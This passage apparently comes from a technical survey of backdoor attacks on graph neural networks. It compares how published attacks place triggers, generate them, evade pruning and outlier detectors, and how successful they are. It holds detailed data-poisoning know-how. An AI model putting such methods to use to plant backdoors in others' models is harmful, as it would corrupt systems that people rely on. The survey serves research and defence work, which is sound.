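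With motifs as triggers, this ranking beat random placement by an average of 14 points against a GCN, 6 against a GIN and 4 against SAGPool, perhaps because a ranking from a GCN surrogate suits another GCN best. The number of candidates, $k$, hardly mattered on NCI1 with a GCN, where the success rate stayed between 97.7% and 98.6% for every value tested. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the subscore is mainly responsible for the attack's success. However, random placement already reached 96.12% there, so no choice of position could have made much difference.

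Three of their baselines test the explainer more directly, because they all use randomly generated subgraphs but differ in where they place them. One places the trigger at random. Another places it at the most important positions, following Xu, Xue and Picek. The third, MaxDCC, places it at the nodes that score highest on a centrality measure that depends only on the graph's structure. The table gives the success rates for GCN, SAGPool and GIN, in that order.

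| Dataset | Random position (%) | Most important, by explainer (%) | Most central, MaxDCC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 51.53, 65.38, 60.53 | 68.35, 64.81, 58.77 | 70.51, 67.31, 80.35 |
| AIDS | 49.38, 38.24, 94.50 | 55.63, 40.58, 95.56 | 93.13, 46.93, 96.52 |
| NCI1 | 76.15, 55.13, 76.13 | 78.89, 85.92, 96.05 | 92.53, 96.03, 98.91 |
| DBLP_v1 | 14.29, 54.22, 39.76 | 15.50, 69.82, 41.76 | 32.66, 55.43, 60.16 |

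The positions GNNExplainer ranks as most important beat random ones in ten of the twelve comparisons, although the gain is below three points in half of them. MaxDCC, which chooses central nodes, beats random placement in all twelve and GNNExplainer in eleven. The averages are 74% for MaxDCC, 64% for GNNExplainer and 56% for random placement. Zheng and colleagues did not test the least important positions.

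Zhang, Jia and colleagues had compared positions by degree before either of these papers, and found little support for hubs.

| Position of the trigger | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Highest degree | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Lowest degree | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Densely connected | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.76 |

Random placement is clearly best only on Twitter, where it beats placement on the highest-degree nodes by about 34 of 245 test graphs. On Bitcoin, placement on the lowest-degree nodes beats random placement by five or six of 110 graphs, but beats placement on the densely connected nodes by only about one.

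### Why the results disagree

Two of these experiments can be compared closely because both use a GIN, random triggers with a density setting of 0.8, and molecules of about 30 atoms. Xu, Xue and Picek lost 4.6 points on Mutagenicity by moving the trigger from random atoms to the most important ones, while Zheng and colleagues gained 19.9 points on NCI1 from the same move. The experiments differ in trigger size (six or seven nodes on Mutagenicity, at most four on NCI1) and poisoning rate (5% on Mutagenicity, 10% on NCI1).

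Trigger size is a plausible cause. The larger trigger succeeded 98% of the time at random positions, so a better position could add at most two percentage points, while the smaller one succeeded only 76% of the time. A small trigger also benefits more from a position that amplifies it. When every feature is 1 and there are two rounds of summing, as in the six-node path, the readout is the sum of $(1+d_i)^2$ over all nodes, where $d_i$ is the degree of node $i$. Adding an edge between nodes of degree $a$ and $b$ raises the readout by $2(a+b)+6$, which is 10 for two nodes of degree 1 and 26 for two hubs of degree 5.

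But size can't be the whole explanation. With GraphSAGE on Mutagenicity, random placement succeeded only 80% of the time, which left room for improvement, yet the most important positions did worse. Zhang, Jia and colleagues' Bitcoin triggers had only three nodes, and placing them on hubs didn't help. The amplification argument also applies mainly to networks that sum their neighbours' vectors. A GCN scales down each neighbour's contribution according to the degrees of both nodes, which works against hubs. On PROTEINS, however, using the most important positions improved the attack on the GCN by 17 points but didn't improve the attack on the GIN.

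The poisoning rate is a less likely cause. With more poisoned graphs, the trigger appears in more surroundings during training, which should help random placement most, because its surroundings vary most. Doubling the rate should therefore shrink the advantage of chosen positions, but that advantage appears in the experiments with the higher rate. None of these papers varies the rate for more than one placement, so this argument is untested.

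The task accounts for part of the disagreement, because "position" means something different in graph classification and node classification. In graph classification, a subgraph trigger replaces edges, so placing it on important nodes can erase evidence for the true class. The node-classification attacks turn on word features, so placing the trigger on important features can add evidence for the true class. This would explain why the most important features ranked last in all six comparisons on Cora and CiteSeer, but it can't explain why graph-classification results conflict with each other.

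The density of the host graph probably matters too. In the dense Twitter graphs, hubs are likely to be linked to one another already, so a dense trigger changes little among them. This is consistent with the poor results for hubs and dense regions on Twitter, but it doesn't explain why triggers on the lowest-degree nodes, where they should add the most edges, succeeded only 55% of the time. The molecules in NCI1 have so few edges that a trigger changes a lot wherever the attacker places it, even on hubs.

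### BA-Logic: making the model treat the trigger as important

All these attacks measure importance with an explainer or a ranking before the model has trained on the trigger. In BA-Logic, a clean-label attack on node classification published in March 2026, Zhang, Ma and Dai instead design the trigger so that the model will treat it as important after training on the poisoned data.

They observe that existing attacks do badly when labels stay correct, and argue that this is because the triggers have little influence on the model's predictions. To test this, they ran an explainer on poisoned nodes and computed the share of the top $k$ nodes that belong to the trigger, which they call the important rate of triggers. It is much like the recall score, but for nodes instead of features. The table compares this rate on Cora, for $k=3$, with each attack's success rate against a GCN. UGBA is a 2023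 attack that keeps a trigger's features similar to those of the attacked node, and DPGBA is a 2024 attack that keeps them within the normal range of the data.

| Attack, with correct labels | Important rate of triggers (%) | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random subgraph | 12.3 | 18.22 |
| GTA | 21.0 | 32.45 |
| DPGBA | 33.8 | 59.55 |
| UGBA | 42.4 | 68.32 |

The two columns rise together, as they should if the argument is correct. But a trigger that changes a prediction must, almost by definition, have influenced it, so the columns would show some correlation whatever made the triggers effective.

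Zhang, Ma and Dai support the argument with a theorem. For a node $v$ with a trigger attached, they bound the probability of the target label by

$$P(f(v)=y_t) \le 2d\,\exp\left(-\frac{\deg(v)\,(1-\gamma)^2\,\|\mu_t-\mu_v\|^2}{2dS^2}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $S$ is the largest value a feature can take, and $\mu_t$ and $\mu_v$ are the average features of the target class and of the node's own class. The bound rises as the rate $\gamma$ rises towards 1, so a trigger with a low rate should have little chance of success.

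The bound gives no information on a dataset like Cora. Cora's features are all 0 or 1, so $\|\mu_t-\mu_v\|^2$ can't exceed $d$, and the exponent can't go below $-\deg(v)/2$. An average Cora paper has about four links, so the bound is at least $2{,}866 \times e^{-2}$, or about 388, while a probability can't exceed 1. The bound could fall below 1 only for papers with 16 or more links. The proof also replaces $\gamma$ with the share of the node's neighbours that belong to the trigger, and assumes that trigger nodes have features typical of the target class. It therefore addresses how many such neighbours a node has, but not how much weight the model learns to give them.

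The attack itself doesn't depend on the theorem. A small neural network takes the features of the attacked node and generates a three-node trigger, with both features and edges. The attacker trains this generator together with a surrogate GCN, in alternating steps like GTA's. GNNExplainer would be too slow here, because it needs its own round of training for every explanation. BA-Logic instead measures the importance of a node $v_j$ by how strongly the target-class score $\tilde y^t$ reacts to a small change in that node's features:

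$$S(v_j) = \left\|\frac{\partial \tilde y^{t}}{\partial x_j}\right\|_2.$$

Simply maximising this quantity for the trigger would produce ever larger gradients and ruin the model. Zhang, Ma and Dai therefore ask only that the trigger's total importance exceed that of the clean nodes around it by a margin $T$:

$$\mathcal{L}_A = \sum_{v} \max\Big(0,\; T - \Big(\sum_{\text{trigger}} S - \sum_{\text{clean}} S\Big)\Big).$$

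On Cora, the margin $T$ is 32. If the trigger nodes have a total importance of 20 and the clean nodes 5, the gap is 15 and the loss is 17. Once the gap reaches 32, the loss is zero and no longer pushes the generator to widen it. The full objective also rewards the target label and keeps the trigger's features similar to those of the node it joins. Arxiv, a network of 169,343 papers, needs a margin of 72, which Zhang, Ma and Dai attribute to its nodes having more clean neighbours for the trigger to outweigh. Setting the margin or the weight of this loss too high makes training unstable and lowers the success rate.

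BA-Logic had a success rate between 94.9% and 100% on all twelve combinations of four datasets (Cora, PubMed, Flickr and Arxiv) and three models (GCN, GAT and GIN), always with a GCN as the surrogate. No competing attack exceeded 72%. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.4 points. One competitor, a clean-label version of Xu, Xue and Picek's attack, chose important nodes with GNNExplainer and used a random subgraph as the trigger. It succeeded only 27% to 32% of the time.

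BA-Logic poisoned 100 nodes on Cora, all from the target class. If this is the same class 0 that has 351 papers in Xu, Xue and Picek's count, about 175 would remain after the experiments set half of all nodes aside for testing, and the attacker would have altered more than half of those. The tests with fewer poisoned nodes are therefore more informative. BA-Logic's success rate was 65% with 10 poisoned nodes, 87% with 20 and 96% with 50, while UGBA reached 15%, 51% and 63%. The increase shows that the poisoned nodes contribute a great deal, but no test used fewer than 10, so these figures don't measure how often the triggers would fool an unpoisoned model.

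BA-Logic also chooses which nodes to poison, preferring those that a clean model is unsure about. Zhang, Ma and Dai tested whether this explains its lead over competing attacks by applying the same selection rule to them. Averaged over the three architectures, the success rate of an attack with a single-node trigger rose from 35% to 57% on Cora, while UGBA's barely changed, and none of the competing attacks exceeded 72% on any dataset. Most of the lead must therefore come from the triggers. Removing the importance loss from BA-Logic greatly lowered its success rate, so the triggers seem to be effective because of this loss.

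For graph classification, Zhang, Ma and Dai replace nodes of target-class graphs with the trigger and compare the trigger's importance with that of the rest of the graph. Averaged over three architectures, the attack's success rate was 92% on MUTAG (188 molecules), 96% on NCI1 and 90% on PROTEINS. The NCI1 models classified only 62% of clean compounds correctly, compared with 73% to 77% for the clean models in Zheng and colleagues' experiments, and models that weak have learned little that could outweigh the trigger.

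## Subgraphs attached to nodes of one large graph

In graph classification, an attacker can change any part of the graph that the model will label, but in node classification all the data form one large graph, and the attacker usually controls very little of it. Most designs since 2023 therefore add a few new nodes as the trigger and link them to the node under attack (the victim), leaving existing nodes and edges unchanged. *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Lin and colleagues), which proposed the UGBA attack, gives the example of a social network that relies on user reports to label malicious accounts, where an attacker can file false reports and link fake accounts to a real one.

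### What changes when the victim is a node

Experiments on these attacks use similar setups. Researchers hide 20% of the nodes during training, then attack half of them and use the other half to measure clean accuracy. 10% or 20% of the nodes have training labels. The attacker attaches triggers to some of the unlabelled nodes and gives those nodes the target label, so the attack adds wrong labels instead of changing correct ones.

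Labels are scarce, so each poisoned node has a large influence. UGBA poisons ten nodes in Cora, only 0.4% of the graph, but this increases the number of labels by roughly 4%. The attacker can't fit triggers to the hidden nodes in advance, so they need a generator or rule that works on new nodes.

The trigger influences the victim only through the edges that attach it. Suppose a victim has four neighbours, every node has one feature with the value 1, and each layer averages a node with its neighbours. If the attacker attaches one trigger node with the value $x$, the victim's average after one round is

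$$\frac{5+x}{6}.$$

With $x=1$ nothing changes, while $x=7$ gives 2 and $x=25$ gives 5. A single trigger node can therefore outweigh the genuine neighbours if its features are extreme enough. The trigger has less effect on a victim with more neighbours.

This partly explains why random subgraphs make poor triggers here. Dai and colleagues attached random three-node triggers to nodes of Arxiv and trained a GraphSAGE model. With 80 poisoned nodes, the attack succeeded less than 0.1% of the time. Two versions of the attack needed 2,400 poisoned nodes to reach success rates of 76% and 86%.

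### Homophily

Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to have similar features or the same label. Papers mostly cite papers on related subjects, for example, and friends often share interests. Researchers usually measure the similarity of two linked nodes by the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors:

$$\cos(x_u, x_v) = \frac{x_u \cdot x_v}{\|x_u\|\,\|x_v\|}.$$

Suppose four features record whether a paper contains the words "neural", "training", "protein" and "enzyme". The victim contains the first two, so its features are $(1,1,0,0)$. A paper it cites contains the first three, $(1,1,1,0)$, so their cosine similarity is $2/\sqrt{6} \approx 0.82$. The attacker attaches a node with features $(0,0,1,1)$, which shares no words with the victim, so their cosine similarity is 0.

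A defender can exploit this difference by deleting edges between the least similar nodes before training. When Dai and colleagues deleted 10% of the edges in Arxiv this way, GTA's success rate fell from 94.8% to 1.4%.

The similarity cut-off for deleting edges depends on the graph. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, deleting the least similar tenth of the edges meant a cut-off of 0.1 on Cora and 0.8 on Arxiv. Two linked Cora papers may share few words, which makes a trigger node harder to distinguish from a real neighbour.

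### UGBA: typical victims and similar neighbours

UGBA combines a rule for choosing which nodes to poison with a generator that builds a trigger for each victim.

Choosing nodes at random can waste the budget on several nodes that teach the model the same thing. Dai and colleagues instead train a GCN on the clean graph and sort the nodes by predicted class. Within each class except the target class, they group similar nodes with K-means, a standard clustering method. They then score each node $v$ in cluster $k$ by

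$$m(v) = \|h_v - h_c^{k}\| + \lambda \deg(v),$$

where $h_v$ is the node's vector in the GCN, $h_c^k$ is the centre of its cluster and $\deg(v)$ is its number of edges. A node close to the centre is typical of its cluster, so a trigger that works on it should work on many similar nodes. The degree term discourages the choice of hubs, because a wrong label on a hub would affect predictions for many neighbours and lower clean accuracy. Both aims call for low scores. The paper's text tells the attacker to pick the highest ones, which is presumably a slip.

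The generator is a small neural network that takes only the victim's features $x_v$ as input. Two trained matrices turn its output into the features and edges of a three-node trigger:

$$h = \text{MLP}(x_v), \qquad X^g = W_f h, \qquad A^g = W_a h.$$

The generator trains against a surrogate GCN $f_s$ to minimise $\mathcal{L}_g + \beta \mathcal{L}_c$. The attack term $\mathcal{L}_g$ adds up, over all nodes, the surrogate's loss on the target label when the node has its trigger. The similarity term covers the edges $E_v$ inside each trigger and the edge that attaches it:

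$$\mathcal{L}_c = \sum_{v}\;\sum_{(j,k)\in E_v} \max\big(0,\; T - \cos(x_j,x_k)\big).$$

With a threshold $T$ of 0.5, an edge with similarity 0.3 adds 0.2 to the loss, and one with similarity 0.7 adds nothing. Training therefore doesn't push the trigger nodes to become copies of the victim.

Like GTA, UGBA alternates between training the surrogate and the generator, but it treats the surrogate's weights as fixed while updating the generator. This saves computation but does not account for how the model will respond to a new trigger.

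The table gives success rates averaged over GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT, with five runs of each. For random subgraphs, it shows the better of two versions.

| Dataset | Poisoned nodes | Random subgraph (%) | GTA (%) | UGBA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 | 42.54 | 90.25 | 96.95 |
| PubMed | 40 | 31.96 | 86.64 | 92.27 |
| Flickr | 80 | 0.00 | 88.64 | 97.43 |
| Arxiv | 160 | 11.26 | 75.01 | 96.59 |

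UGBA beat GTA by 5 to 9 points on the first three datasets and by 22 on Arxiv. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.4 points. UGBA's success rate stayed above 90% when the defender deleted edges between dissimilar nodes.

On Flickr, random subgraphs never produced the target label, so ordinary model errors can't explain UGBA's 97% success rate. The triggers might still fool a model that has no backdoor. Dai and colleagues also tested TDGIA and AGIA, two attacks that add nodes at test time without tampering with training. Against a GCN with edge pruning, these reached 77% on Flickr and 66% on Arxiv, compared with 99.9% and 94% for UGBA. If the rates count the same target label, added nodes alone can fool a model with no backdoor most of the time.

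### DPGBA: trigger nodes that look ordinary

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two feature vectors and ignores their lengths. A trigger node with features $(10,10,0,0)$ has a similarity of 1 with the victim $(1,1,0,0)$, although its nonzero values are ten times as large. Training tends to produce such nodes because larger values give the trigger more weight against the victim's genuine neighbours.

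Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, found that UGBA's trigger nodes on PubMed lie far from the real ones. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, to detect outliers, since it reconstructs unusual patterns badly. When they discarded the 3% of nodes it rated most unusual, UGBA's success rate fell from 92% to zero.

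Their own attack, DPGBA, uses the same kind of generator as UGBA but trains it on a different objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_T + \alpha \mathcal{L}_D + \beta \mathcal{L}_E.$$

The attack term $\mathcal{L}_T$ is a weighted version of UGBA's. Node $v$ has weight $e^{-p_v}$, where $p_v$ is the probability the surrogate already assigns to the target label for that node. A node with a probability of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.90, and a node with 0.9 gets 0.41, so training focuses more on the victim nodes that are hardest to push to the target label.

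The term $\mathcal{L}_D$ makes the trigger nodes look ordinary. A second network, the detector $f_d$, learns to output a value near 1 for real nodes and near 0 for trigger nodes:

$$\mathcal{L}_D = \sum_{v \in V_s} \log f_d(v) + \sum_{g} \log\big(1 - f_d(g)\big).$$

The detector is trained to raise this quantity and the generator to lower it. If the detector scores a trigger node at 0.1, that node contributes $-0.11$. If the generator then changes the node so that it scores 0.9, the contribution falls to $-2.30$. The set $V_s$ contains only typical real nodes, those that an autoencoder reconstructs about as well as the average node. Otherwise, the generator could evade the detector by imitating the outliers in real datasets.

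Ordinary-looking triggers are harder for the victim's model to learn, which the term $\mathcal{L}_E$ tries to offset. Write $\tilde z_i$ for the surrogate's vector for node $i$ with its trigger, $z_j$ for its vector for a clean node $j$, and $S$ for cosine similarity. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_E = -\sum_{i,j} S(\tilde z_i, \tilde z_j) \;-\; \sum_{i}\sum_{j \in \text{target}} \log \frac{S(\tilde z_i, z_j)}{S(\tilde z_i, z_j) + \sum_{k \notin \text{target}} S(\tilde z_i, z_k)}.$$

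The first sum draws together the vectors of all nodes with triggers, even when the nodes themselves are very different. The second moves these vectors towards the target class and away from other classes.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues used larger budgets than Dai and colleagues on Flickr and Arxiv. The success rates are again averages over three architectures.

| Dataset | Poisoned nodes | GTA (%) | UGBA (%) | DPGBA (%) |
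|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 96.7 |
| PubMed | 40 | 88.1 | 92.5 | 92.6 |
| Flickr | 160 | 88.6 | 94.9 | 96.4 |
| Arxiv | 565 | 92.5 | 98.2 | 95.1 |

DPGBA is about as effective as UGBA unless the defender removes outliers. In that case, DPGBA still succeeds about 90% of the time or more, while GTA and UGBA drop to zero. But DPGBA's objective doesn't require linked nodes to be similar. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SPEAR*, later found that pruning edges between dissimilar nodes cut DPGBA's success rate on Arxiv from 95% to zero.

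On Arxiv, increasing the number of poisoned nodes from 160 to 565 raised GTA's success rate from 75.0% to 92.5%, but UGBA's only from 96.6% to 98.2%. This suggests that, without a defence, UGBA's main benefit is that it needs fewer poisoned nodes.

### EUMC: triggers taken from the attacked graph

UGBA and DPGBA each support only one target label. To control several, an attacker could train a separate generator for each. Li and colleagues tried this with UGBA on Flickr, which has seven classes. The average success rate was 99.7% with one target label, 98.1% with two, 65.5% with three, 49.2% with four and 24.7% with seven. Multiplying the rate by the number of labels gives about 197 percentage points for two, three and four labels, which is roughly the total we would see if two generators worked and the rest failed. Adding a third and fourth label therefore gave the attacker no more control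 overall.

EUMC, which Li and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, replaces the generators with a pool of stored subgraphs. The attacker picks unlabelled nodes at random and collects the nodes around each one to form small candidate subgraphs. They then attach each candidate $t$ to the nodes they plan to poison, chosen by clustering as in UGBA, and measure the average change in a clean GCN's predicted probabilities:

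$$\text{APS}_t = \frac{1}{|V_P|}\sum_{v \in V_P}\big[f(v \text{ with } t) - f(v)\big].$$

The result, called the attachment probability shift, has one entry per class. If attaching a subgraph raises the average probability of one class from 0.10 to 0.45, the subgraph's entry for that class is 0.35. The attacker discards candidate subgraphs whose largest entry is 0.2 or less, assigns each of the rest to the class where its entry is largest, and keeps the best 40 per class.

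To attack a node, the attacker chooses the stored five-node subgraph for the desired label that is most similar to the victim. The attacker then links the victim to the most similar node in that subgraph and to any others above a similarity threshold. More links make the trigger stronger but easier to notice. The attacker then trains the stored subgraphs against a surrogate model, using an objective with an attack term for all the target labels and a similarity term like UGBA's. After training, the subgraphs are no longer exact copies of parts of the graph.

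The selection step favours subgraphs that already mislead a model without a backdoor. For example, a paper linked to several database papers looks somewhat like a database paper. Some of EUMC's success may therefore come from evidence that any GNN would use. Li and colleagues do not report how often the finished triggers fool a clean model.

A December 2024 preprint reports tests of EUMC on six datasets, with every class as a target. These include Facebook, a network of 22,470 pages, and Bitcoin, a network of 203,769 transactions.

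| Dataset | Target labels | Poisoned nodes | GTA (%) | UGBA (%) | DPGBA (%) | EUMC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 100 | 87.7 | 83.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| PubMed | 3 | 150 | 86.9 | 88.9 | 91.5 | 96.4 |
| Bitcoin | 3 | 300 | 79.2 | 76.4 | 80.1 | 90.6 |
| Facebook | 4 | 100 | 76.0 | 84.9 | 86.6 | 91.7 |
| Flickr | 7 | 300 | 93.1 | 24.6 | 53.5 | 90.4 |
| Arxiv | 40 | 800 | 68.4 | 63.7 | 68.8 | 83.8 |

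These rates would be above zero even if the model ignored the trigger. Random subgraphs scored 14.3% on Cora, 33.3% on PubMed and 2.5% on Arxiv, which is 100% divided by the number of classes in each dataset. The budgets are also larger than UGBA's. On Cora, the attacker adds about one label for every five already in the training set, although the added labels are spread over seven classes.

Li and colleagues attribute the failure of UGBA and DPGBA to generators too simple to handle many labels. Yet GTA also uses generators, and it beat EUMC on Flickr. GTA has no similarity constraint, so it can give each label's trigger very distinctive features, whereas UGBA must keep all its triggers similar to the victim. The constraint may therefore be a bigger obstacle than the generator. GTA's distinctive features also make its triggers easy to remove, and edge pruning reduced its success on Flickr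 to 15%, close to the floor.

The random subgraphs did much worse here than in graph classification, where Khan and colleagues used them to control ten labels. Li and colleagues sample the features of the trigger nodes at random from the training graph, so the features vary from one trigger to the next. Only the pattern of edges stays the same, and very little information about that pattern reaches the victim node through its link to the trigger.

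EUMC also depends more on features than on edges. On Flickr, starting the pool with random edges lowered the success rate from 89.4% to 82.0%, while starting it with random features lowered the rate to 61.5%. Results varied widely between architectures, with a standard deviation of 37 points in the random-feature test. On Arxiv, the full attack succeeded 98.6% of the time on a GAT and 78.3% on a GCN.

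Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.4 points. On Bitcoin, it stayed at 78.3% under every attack and defence, as it would if the model gave nearly every clean node the same label. The Bitcoin results are therefore weak evidence that the attack preserves normal behaviour.

### CP-GBA: one set of subgraphs for several kinds of training

The attacks described so far assume supervised learning, in which the victim trains a GNN directly on labelled nodes. In contrastive learning, a GNN first learns without labels to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same node and its surroundings. A small classifier then learns to predict labels from these vectors. In prompt learning, the user keeps a pre-trained GNN fixed and trains a classifier and prompts, which are small additions to the input.

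Liu and Li (2025), in *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers*, show that triggers made for supervised models often fail against models trained in other ways. On PubMed, UGBA succeeded 92.5% of the time against a supervised model but only 38.2% against one trained with prompts. DPGBA's success rate fell from 92.6% to 19.6%. The supervised figures match the averages Zhang, Lin and colleagues reported across three architectures, so Liu and Li may have copied them instead of rerunning the attacks.

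Their attack, CP-GBA, stores subgraphs for a single target label. The attacker prepares them in three steps:

1. **Encoding.** Starting from labelled nodes of the target class, the attacker collects small subgraphs and uses a clean GCN to compute a vector for each.
2. **Clustering.** They group these vectors with K-means and keep the most representative subgraphs. Liu and Li call the result a condensed set.
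3. **Refinement.** They alternate between training prompts and a classifier on a fixed GNN and adjusting the subgraphs so that this combination predicts the target label.

The refinement step minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Trans}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{Ste}}$. The first term is the loss on the target label for nodes with a trigger, and the second penalises links between dissimilar nodes, as in UGBA. For each victim node, the attacker uses the stored subgraph whose vectors are most similar to the node's.

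The table shows success rates averaged over supervised, contrastive and prompt-based victim models. In each dataset, 20% of the nodes in the training graph have labels.

| Dataset | GTA (%) | UGBA (%) | DPGBA (%) | CP-GBA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 50 | 63 | 44 | 96 |
| PubMed | 68 | 70 | 67 | 96 |
| Facebook | 41 | 65 | 48 | 94 |
| Arxiv | 24 | 70 | 73 | 92 |

On Cora, a set of 20 stored subgraphs worked about as well as a set of 100. The success rate rose as the subgraphs grew to five nodes, then levelled off.

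The experiments may make transfer look easier than it is. In the prompt-based tests, the attacker's and victim's GNNs were both trained on Cora before the attack, whichever dataset was attacked. The prompt-based victims are also weak. Even without an attack, the PubMed victim was only 43% accurate, not far above the 33% expected from random guessing among three classes.

Liu and Li credit the improvement to prompt-based refinement and report lower success with supervised or contrastive refinement. On Cora, success rates were 74% to 96% for three prompt methods, 90% to 92% for two contrastive methods and 81% to 84% for two supervised ones, so the advantage depends on the prompt method. Clean accuracy also ranged from about 33% with prompts to 83% with supervised training, a larger difference than the attacker's way of refining triggers should cause. The results may come from different kinds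 of victim, in which case they don't measure the benefit of prompt-based refinement.

Liu and Li's theoretical argument doesn't settle the matter either. They argue that a well-trained GNN can produce every possible output vector, so some addition to the graph must produce the vector the attacker wants. But their proof shows only that a suitable GNN can produce every class label, a finite set. Even if a GNN could produce every output vector, that would not show that a five-node trigger is enough, or that the same trigger works on a different model.

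### SPEAR: a trigger with no added nodes or edges

Every attack above needs at least one edge between the trigger and the victim, and a defender can look for such edges. SPEAR, by Ding and colleagues, changes only some of the victim's own features. Earlier attacks did this too, including those that use an explainer to place the trigger. *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task* (2024) also leaves the edges and labels unchanged. Unlike these attacks, SPEAR uses a trained generator to compute the changes for each victim.

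The attacker first chooses which nodes to poison. In BA-Logic, for example, they train a clean GNN and take the nodes in each predicted class whose predicted labels are least certain, so that the nodes' own features compete less with the trigger. UGBA does almost the opposite and prefers typical nodes, yet the papers on UGBA and SPEAR both report better results than with random selection.

The attacker then chooses features that matter for the graph as a whole. Let $r(S)$ measure how well the clean model predicts labels from a set of features $S$ alone, and let $D$ be the set of all features. The importance of feature $m$ is its average contribution when added to sets of every size:

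$$\phi(m) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{m\}} \binom{|D|-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[r(S \cup \{m\}) - r(S)\big].$$

Suppose $r$ is 0 with neither of two features $a$ and $b$, 0.4 with only $a$, 0.2 with only $b$ and 0.5 with both. Adding $a$ raises $r$ by 0.4 when $b$ is absent and by 0.3 when $b$ is present, so the importance of $a$ is the average, 0.35. The importance of $b$ is 0.15. The attacker uses the highest-scoring features for every victim and can exclude sensitive ones, such as credit records, that would be hard to change unnoticed.

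Xu and colleagues had slightly less success when they put a fixed trigger on the most important features. SPEAR's generator can vary the size and direction of each change, so it doesn't have to add evidence for the victim node's original class. It takes information from the victim's neighbourhood as input and adds its output to the chosen features. When Ding and colleagues removed this input, the success rate fell by 22 percentage points on Cora but by only 1 on Arxiv.

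A further loss term is meant to keep the altered features similar to the original ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} = -\sum_v \log\big(1 + \alpha(1 - \cos(x_v, \tau_v))\big),$$

where $\tau_v$ is the feature vector after the change. As printed, this has the wrong sign. With $\alpha=1$, an unchanged node contributes 0 and a node with a similarity of 0.5 contributes $-0.41$, so minimising the loss would reward larger changes.

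In the main experiments, the attacker poisoned less than 1% of the training nodes and changed 2% of the features, or five features if that was more. This came to about 29 features on Cora, 10 on PubMed and 5 on Arxiv. The attack success rates were, in the same order, 98.9%, 95.0% and 97.0%, with no loss of clean accuracy. On PubMed and Arxiv, the rate stayed above 89% when the attacker poisoned only 0.05% of the training nodes, or about 8 nodes on PubMed and 68 on Arxiv.

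Ding and colleagues report that SPEAR remained highly effective on Arxiv when the attacker could change only one of the 128 features. A single feature would probably need a large change to have that effect, which the budget allows because it limits only the number of altered features. In the five-feature version, however, removing outliers lowered the success rate by only eight points, so most of the altered nodes can't have been extreme.

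SPEAR is a borderline case of a subgraph trigger, because a defender searching for an unusual group of nodes or edges would find nothing. But altered features and attached nodes can have similar effects inside the GNN. In the averaging example, attaching a node with the value 25 raises the victim's average from 1 to 5, while changing the victim's own value to 25 raises it to 5.8. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) treats both kinds of attack as disturbances of homophily, since each can make the victim's features inconsistent with its neighbours'.

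## How the designs compare on attacker knowledge and attack success

An attacker using SPEAR must be able to change the target node's features, while one using UGBA must be able to link new nodes to it. Papers usually summarize these requirements with a single label, such as "black-box". The label is a poor guide to them, because an attack can need very little knowledge of the model and still require access that few attackers have.

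### What each attack requires

An attacker may have any of seven distinct powers: altering training data, changing labels, knowing the model's architecture, seeing its gradients, querying its outputs, controlling its training, and altering inputs at test time. An attacker normally needs a copy of the model to compute its gradients.

| Attack | Alters training data | Changes labels | Knows architecture | Gradients used | Queries target | Controls training | Change at test time |
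|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subgraph | Yes | Yes | No | None | No | No | Replaces edges |
| GTA, as designed | Attacker's own data | Not needed | Yes | Target's | Not needed | Yes | Replaces a subgraph |
| TRAP | Yes | Yes | No | Surrogate's | No | No | Adds or deletes edges |
| Motif-Backdoor | Yes | Presumably | No | None | Yes | Unclear | Replaces edges |
| Feature trigger placed by GNNExplainer (2023) | Yes | Yes | In effect | Target's | Not needed | In effect | Changes features |
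| UGBA, DPGBA, EUMC, CP-GBA | Yes | Adds labels | No | Surrogate's | No | No | Attaches nodes |
| BA-Logic | Yes | No | No | Surrogate's | No | No | Attaches nodes |

The entries for TRAP, Motif-Backdoor, the 2023 feature trigger and CP-GBA start from the threat model in each attack's paper. The other entries are inferred from the steps of each attack.

Every attack here needs access to the training process and later to the input that the model will label. Attackers often need to read data as well as alter it, which researchers tend to understate in their threat models. Liu and Li assume that a CP-GBA attacker sees a small part of the training data, but in their method the attacker trains a clean GCN on the whole training graph and refines the triggers on all of its unlabelled nodes. The random-subgraph attack needs far less information, since the average graph size is enough to set the trigger's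 size.

Attackers who fit the trigger to each input must also read that input at test time. For the 2023 feature trigger, they run GNNExplainer on the clean model for every node they attack, so they must keep a copy of that model.

The attacker's ability to change labels can be the hardest assumption to explain. Liu and Li describe an attacker who creates fake users on a social network, whose public data others later collect to train models. This explains how the trigger nodes get into the data, but not how the attacker gives other users' accounts the target label, which CP-GBA also requires. Dai and colleagues' example of false user reports explains the relabelling, but only on networks that label accounts from such reports.

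### What "black-box" and "gray-box" mean in these papers

In research on adversarial attacks, a white-box attacker knows a model's internals, while a black-box attacker can only query it. Yang and colleagues use this distinction when they review earlier work, but they call TRAP black-box even though its attacker never queries the target. They assume only that the attacker can poison some training data and does not know the victim's architecture or parameters.

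Liu and Li make almost the same assumptions for CP-GBA but call them gray-box rather than black-box. Their attacker knows even less about the victim's model, and doesn't know whether it uses supervised, contrastive or prompt learning.

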